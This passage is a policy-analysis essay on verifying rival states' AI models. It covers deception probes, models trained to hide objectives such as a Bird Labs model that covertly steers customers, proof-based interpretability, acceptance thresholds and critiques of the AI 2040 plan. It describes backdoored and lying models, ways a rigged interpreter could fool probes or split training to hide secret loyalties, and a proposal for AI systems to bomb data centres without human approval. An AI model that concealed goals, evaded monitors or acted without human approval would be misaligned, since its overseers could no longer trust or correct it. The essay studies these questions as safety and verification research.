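A single-purpose activation reader could test whether a model is lying when it denies a particular aim, but early results were poor. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it, and confirmed the beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Three detectors, two of them probes, were right 81 to 85 per cent of the time on models that were merely told to lie, but only 50 to 65 per cent of the time on the trained models, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The paper concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

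Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on several of the same kinds of model. They trained larger probes on about 150,000 transcripts labelled as true or false. To test a model, they asked whether it had a certain goal. After it denied this, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". On five of eight models, the probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997 at separating false denials from true ones. But comparing the probabilities the model itself gave to the two answers worked about as well across all eight, with a median score of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

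One model had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with users on the free tier. When the model was told in its instructions that the user was a business customer, the probe caught 94 per cent of its false denials, with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate. When it was told that the user was on the free tier, the probe caught 2 per cent, no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting. Similarly, a probe might find no sign of lying when a rival's model denied a plan to attack radar stations, until the model was told in its instructions that a war had begun.

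### Explanations that come with a proof

An interpreter needs no trust at all if it supplies a proof that a simple program can check. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out such a method for very small networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a verifier V that takes a network's weights θ and an explanation E of how the network works:

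V(θ, E) ≤ the network's true accuracy

Mathematicians prove once that this holds for any weights and any explanation. A poor or dishonest explanation can then produce a low, uninformative number but not a false guarantee, so it would not matter if the rival's own interpreter wrote it.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer networks, each with about 8,300 weights, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The task has 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The networks had learned to pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attended to. The table shows how using more of this explanation shortened the proof but weakened the guarantee.

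| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92 |
| Treat the network's parts separately | 2^25 | 95.3 |
| Also use how attention grows with the numbers | 2^21 | 70.2 |

The proof that treats the parts separately takes about four million times less work than running every input, but its guarantee is weaker because the verifier has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. In a network with many layers, these assumptions compound until the guarantee is worthless.

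Like the bound in *Pando*, these guarantees cover only average accuracy. With 95.3 per cent accuracy guaranteed, the network could still do anything on about 790,000 of the inputs. A useful proof would therefore have to cover every message in the situations the agreement names.

Later researchers extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applied it to a kind of layer that the first networks lacked, and *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) obtained guarantees close to the true accuracy for many networks trained on an algebra task. People had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build one automatically, in principle, from a dictionary of features that spans all of a network's layers. Its main tests used a language model with 33 million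 weights, roughly ten thousand times smaller than a model with hundreds of billions. Even at that size, the guarantees were useful only for single layers, not for the whole model.

Other kinds of proof have similar limits. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) builds small circuits so that a program can either confirm a claim about them or return a counterexample, but it does not attempt whole language models. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, calculates a network's average output from its weights without running it on examples. The method could eventually help with rare events that sampling misses, but so far it works for simple, untrained networks with random weights. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) confirmed in August that proof methods still apply only to small models.

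### What a narrow tool misses

A narrow tool can find only what its builders chose to look for. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 deception probes. Using the one probe that worked best across all kinds of deception raised the average score by 0.032, while using the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. To get the larger gain, inspectors would have to know in advance which kind of deception to expect, and a rival would try to use a different kind.

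Using more probes, like using more interpreters, produces more false alarms. If each of 100 probes wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest models, and their errors are independent, an honest model has a 63 per cent chance of being flagged by at least one (1 − 0.99^100).

The evidence from auditing experiments mostly favours broad tools, such as the questioning tools that did best in AuditBench. Cold Takes predicts that AIs without limits will eventually be more powerful. A state that used only narrow tools would face less risk from its own interpreter, but it would be more likely to miss dangers in the rival's model.

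### A broad interpreter proposes and a narrow tool confirms

The states can combine the two by letting an interpreter that nobody trusts search the model, and acting only on findings that a trusted narrow tool confirms:

1. The broad interpreter examines the target inside the sealed facility.
2. It submits a finding in an agreed form, such as a message that triggers an attack, or a goal together with the instructions under which the model pursues it.
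3. The narrow tool tests that finding. For a message, it only has to run the model and record the result. For a goal, it could be a probe that tests the model's denial.
4. Only the narrow tool's answer leaves the facility.

The Bird Labs model shows why this could work. The probe was useless until someone gave the model the right instructions. A broad interpreter could search for those instructions, and the probe could then test the denial without either state having to trust the search.

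Suppose the broad interpreter finds the hidden objective in 60 per cent of the models that have one, and the narrow tool confirms 90 per cent of true findings and 1 per cent of false ones. The analysts again start with a 20 per cent probability that the model has a hidden objective. The table shows the updated probability, in per cent, for an honest interpreter and two rigged ones.

| Broad interpreter | After a confirmed finding | After no confirmed finding |
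|---|---|---|
| Honest, but wrongly accuses 10 per cent of honest models | 99 | 10 |
| Rigged to accuse every honest model too | 93 | 10 |
| Rigged to say nothing about the rival's models | No findings to confirm | 20 |

Without the narrow tool, an accusation from an interpreter that accused every model would leave the probability at 20 per cent. If the accusation passes the tool's check, the probability rises to 93 per cent, because false accusations rarely pass. But the tool can test only the findings it receives. If the interpreter reports nothing, either because it was rigged or because it failed to find anything, the inspecting state must again trust the interpreter.

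The 1 per cent rate assumes one finding per model. If a hostile interpreter could submit 100 false findings, it would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one confirmed, the same as the chance of a false alarm from the 100 probes. The states would therefore need to limit the number of findings, at least when a probe checks them. A hostile interpreter could also search for wording that fools the probe, much as Ladner and Althoff found wording that changed a dictionary's readings. To guard against this, the narrow tool could test the same wording on models known to be harmless, or write its own variations. Neither precaution is necessary when the finding is a message that makes the model attack, because rerunning the model shows whether the message works.

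Google's system for detecting cyberattack requests uses the opposite order. A probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent, to a language model. This saves money for a company that trusts both, but between rivals it would leave the final decision on uncertain cases to the language model, which is harder to check than the probe.

Confirming a finding does not depend on who proposed it, so the states could accept findings from either side's interpreter, a third party or a defector. More searchers would also make a clean verdict somewhat stronger evidence. If two honest interpreters each independently found 60 per cent of hidden objectives, together they would find 84 per cent, and the probability of a hidden objective after no confirmed finding would fall from 10 to about 6 per cent. This improvement still depends on both interpreters reporting what they find,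 and only a proof the narrow tool could check itself would remove that dependence.

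## Deciding whether to accept the rival's model

However many interpreters a state uses, some chance of a hidden objective remains, and the state has to decide whether that chance is small enough. Let P be the remaining probability, C_r the loss from refusing a clean model and C_d the loss from accepting a model with a hidden objective. Refusing a clean model might wreck the agreement, and being deceived might leave the state without radar at the start of a war. Accepting costs P × C_d on average and refusing costs (1 − P) × C_r, so the state should accept if

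P < C_r / (C_r + C_d)

If deception would be 99 times as harmful as a mistaken refusal, the threshold is 1 per cent. The table applies that threshold to the running example, in which the analysts start from a 20 per cent probability and each interpreter has a 95 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

| Evidence | Remaining probability (per cent) | Accept? |
|---|---|---|
| One clean verdict | 1.3 | No |
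| Two clean verdicts, independent errors | 0.07 | Yes |
| Two clean verdicts, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Two clean verdicts, errors correlated at 0.8 | 1.1 | No |
| Two clean verdicts, independent errors, but only 35 per cent detection on the real model | 10 | No |

Two clean verdicts are enough as long as the correlation stays below about 0.75. If being deceived were 999 times as bad as mistakenly refusing, the threshold would be 0.1 per cent and the correlation would have to be below about 0.02. The states could confirm a correlation that low only with a very large test.

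### The unknown that matters most

The decision depends most on the detection rate for the rival's real model, which is also the figure tests reveal least about. One clean verdict meets the 1 per cent threshold only if that rate is above about 96 per cent, and two independent ones only if it is above about 81 per cent. If the rate is 35 per cent, the state would need nine independent clean verdicts, and 37 per cent of honest models would trigger a false alarm from at least one of the nine interpreters.

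The analysts' starting probability matters too. With a 35 per cent detection rate, two independent clean verdicts are enough only if the analysts already believed the rival was honest, putting the chance of dishonesty at about 2 per cent. The false-alarm rate matters much less.

The state can also reduce the harm it would suffer if it were deceived. Suppose it built backup radars that the rival's model could not reach, cutting that harm from 99 times the harm of a mistaken refusal to 19 times. The threshold would rise to 5 per cent, and one clean verdict from an interpreter with 95 per cent detection would be enough. Backup radars might be easier to build than a better interpreter, and the state could test them without the rival's help.

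### Who sets the threshold

No interpreter can supply C_r or C_d, because they are judgements about political and military losses. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Two states that could not agree on a threshold for hidden objectives might similarly leave objectives out of their agreement and restrict what their AI systems may control.

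A threshold is also easy to change. A cheat could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions in which this would work best. An opponent of an AI agreement could always point to some training method that nobody had tried on the interpreters. Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more uncertainty. Domestic opponents then use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard, which requires more intrusive access. He recommends testing possible ways to cheat against threat models agreed beforehand, with independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. A government could also write down its threshold before the inspection, so that it could not choose one to fit the verdict.

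### When interpreters disagree or cannot prove an accusation

One accusation cancels one clean verdict if the interpreters have the error rates in the example and err independently, so the state needs two more clean verdicts than accusations to get below 1 per cent. With one of each, the remaining 20 per cent is too high to accept the model, but the model is still probably clean, so the state would have no good reason to accuse its rival of cheating. It needs a way to withhold acceptance without making an accusation, such as a pause of fixed length during which the rival does not deploy the model. During the pause, inspectors could proceed as follows:

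1. Ask the accusing interpreter for an attack that others can rerun, and refuse the model if it supplies one.
2. If it cannot supply one, turn the accusation into a narrower claim that a probe or an experiment can test.
3. Run further interpreters from a list that both states fixed before the inspection. Otherwise either state could keep adding interpreters until it got the answer it wanted.
4. When the time runs out, apply the threshold to all the evidence.

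The decision is harder when the only interpreter reports a prohibited objective but offers nothing that others can check. The probability that the model has such an objective is then 83 per cent, or 64 per cent if the interpreter's detection rate on the real model is only 35 per cent, so the state should refuse the model. But the rival cannot tell whether the report was invented. The agreement could allow a state to refuse on these grounds without treating the refusal as a finding of cheating, and limit how often each state may do so.

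An unsupported accusation could also trigger a search of the rival's records. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a way to search computing records. The inspected state commits to its records in advance and keeps the originals. The inspecting state can later demand a random sample, which goes into a secure environment that releases only an answer in an agreed format. Using this method on training records might confirm or weaken the suspicion without exposing the rest of the data. Daley suggests increasing the consequences in steps, starting with measures such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access.

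### When the model changes after inspection

A clean verdict applies only to one file of weights, run with the instructions and tools that the inspectors examined. Even brief further training could add a hidden objective, so the states should treat an updated model as a new one. The analysts should not lower their starting probability that the new model has a hidden objective just because the previous version passed, since a rival that planned to cheat might wait for a version to pass before adding one.

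Risk accumulates with frequent updates. If a state accepted twelve monthly updates, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a hidden objective, the chance that at least one had a hidden objective would be about 11 per cent (1 − 0.99^12). To keep the yearly chance below 1 per cent, the chance for each update would have to be about 0.08 per cent or less. Two clean verdicts would barely meet that limit if they were independent, and would miss it if they were correlated. The states could reduce the risk by limiting the number of updates, or by replaying the extra training to confirm that it used only agreed data.

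They would also need to know that the rival was running the version that passed. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record a data centre's network traffic. A verifier could use the records to check that the data centre ran only approved models with approved surrounding software, and to trace each computation to a machine and a time. A military system that runs on a ship or a missile battery would be outside such a data centre.

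A model that keeps learning while in use has no final version to inspect. The plan *AI 2040* imagines a Chinese company getting early results with such a model in 2031. American regulators want to ban these models, partly because safety checks rely on studying a model before release, and the two countries' presidents eventually agree to a ban. States that relied on interpreters would have the same reason to ban such models.

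### Signs that an inspection is failing

Inspectors can often notice that something is wrong without knowing the rival's real aims.

| Sign | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An interpreter gets a perfect score on every test | The planted objectives are too easy to find | Add distilled models and models trained not to confess |
| Two versions of an interpreter disagree about more than 10 per cent of models | At least one is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time | Assume a lower detection rate until new tests explain the difference |
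| Nobody can rerun the findings | The interpreter is guessing or inventing | Use the findings only as leads |
| The interpreters never disagree | They share blind spots | Add one that uses a different kind of evidence |
| A government changes its threshold after the verdict | It has already decided for other reasons | Seal the threshold beforehand |

The 10 per cent figure follows from counting. When two versions disagree about a model, one must be wrong, so two versions that each err on 5 per cent of models can disagree about at most 10 per cent. Inspectors can therefore discover that an interpreter's measured error rate is too low by comparing versions, even on models whose aims nobody knows. If a newer version flags a model that the older one cleared, the newer version may be better, and inspectors should run both on the same planted-objective models before deciding which result to accept.

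### How much weight the AI 2040 plan gives to reading models

The most detailed proposal for a deal between the United States and China, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, makes little use of interpreters. Published in July 2026 as a sequel to *AI 2027*, it presents its recommendation as a story. In the story, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries locate about 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. The argument for safety then rests mainly on containment. The AIs cannot leave the data centres, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them.

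The *AI 2040 transparency plan* deals with hidden objectives by relying on records of how each model was trained. American and Chinese monitors track every step of training, and the records become public, so outsiders can check them if a developer lies about a model's goals. The weights and activations stay in a database that no person can view directly, but anyone can buy computing time in the data centre, experiment on partly trained models and ask an AI to analyse them. An interpreter could presumably work there, although the deal does not depend on one. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a related document for a single leading company, which briefly mentions AIs that would monitor an agreement and report only one bit about compliance.

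Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he expects interpretability to help researchers make AIs more honest once strong containment is in place. But he said that even if a probe found no secret plotting and researchers understood how training had made the AI honest, this would not prove that it would stay honest in untested situations. His greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous. He thinks anyone who builds superintelligence must accept this risk, and that people who find it unacceptable should favour a complete shutdown.

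Training records can also miss harmful material. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (May 2026), which is about models that secretly serve a particular person or group, warns that an attacker could split the harmful material between early and late training so that each stage looks innocent. An interpreter that read the finished model might find what the records missed, but Forethought's newsletter on the agenda lists whether interpretability can detect secret loyalties as an open question.

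Since each method can miss what the other finds, a state has good reason to use both. Suppose an audit of the training records would expose half of the hidden objectives an interpreter had missed. If the audit found nothing, the probability of a hidden objective after one clean verdict from the interpreter would fall from 1.3 to about 0.7 per cent, below the threshold. But the inspected state would have to open its training records, which is a lot to ask for a military model. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for mobile AI-enabled weapons to face severe political obstacles.

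In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, an evaluator at METR, which assesses AI companies' risks, welcomes the proposed openness. METR had to send companies a fixed list of questions. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security by asking about unlocked doors instead of seeing the blueprints. With full access, investigators would not have to know in advance which facts mattered. But the evaluator expects that states and companies will probably settle for a weaker system based on outside audits.

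Other researchers disagree about how much a deal can rely on such evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks verification and very strong transparency are enough to "go pretty far". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects people who work with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers. If he is right, better records and more interpreters could make a government more confident without improving its decision.

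### Whether verification can keep the states committed

Critics of *AI 2040* argue that even perfect monitoring would not sustain the deal. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman accepts that monitoring can help show whether a state has broken a rule, but says it cannot give either state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. He adds that a supposedly trustless system still requires trust in the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the body that settles disputes. Daley similarly argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none.

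Friedman also reports the project's estimate that the agreement would have about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. That is roughly 6 per cent a year, so a state that accepted a model at the 1 per cent threshold might have more to fear from the agreement's collapse than from the model. He would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can reverse.

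Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. Each country can destroy the other's newer data centres, but short of that, their leaders can only bargain and threaten. Radar can detect a missile launch, which gives nuclear deterrence a clear signal, but the warning of a dangerous AI would be more like a verdict from experts who often disagree. An interpreter's accusation would have the same weakness unless it came with an attack that both sides could rerun. According to a reply from the plan's side, the team considered imposing more structure, would welcome a better procedure, and still thinks openness with improvised bargaining is better than the present situation.

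In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson doubts that a state would carry out the threat. A country that destroyed a cheat's data centres would expect to lose its own in return, so it might not act. New leaders might also care less about the danger, and a few days' hesitation could be too long. Kokotajlo answered in the interview that this expected loss is deliberate. It should stop governments from destroying data centres over lesser quarrels such as trade disputes, which they can handle with tariffs and ordinary diplomacy, while leaving them able to act against something worse.

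Davidson suggests, as one possible remedy, letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. An interpreter's verdict would be a very poor trigger for such an attack, because in the running example 17 per cent of the models it flagged would be clean.

Weak enforcement also affects the analysts' starting probability that the rival has cheated, because a rival is more likely to cheat if it expects to escape punishment. Suppose the rival would gain as much from successful cheating as it would lose from punishment. If 95 per cent of cheating is detected, the rival should expect a net loss from cheating as long as punishment follows more than about 5 per cent of detections. At a 35 per cent detection rate, it should expect a net gain even if every detection is punished.
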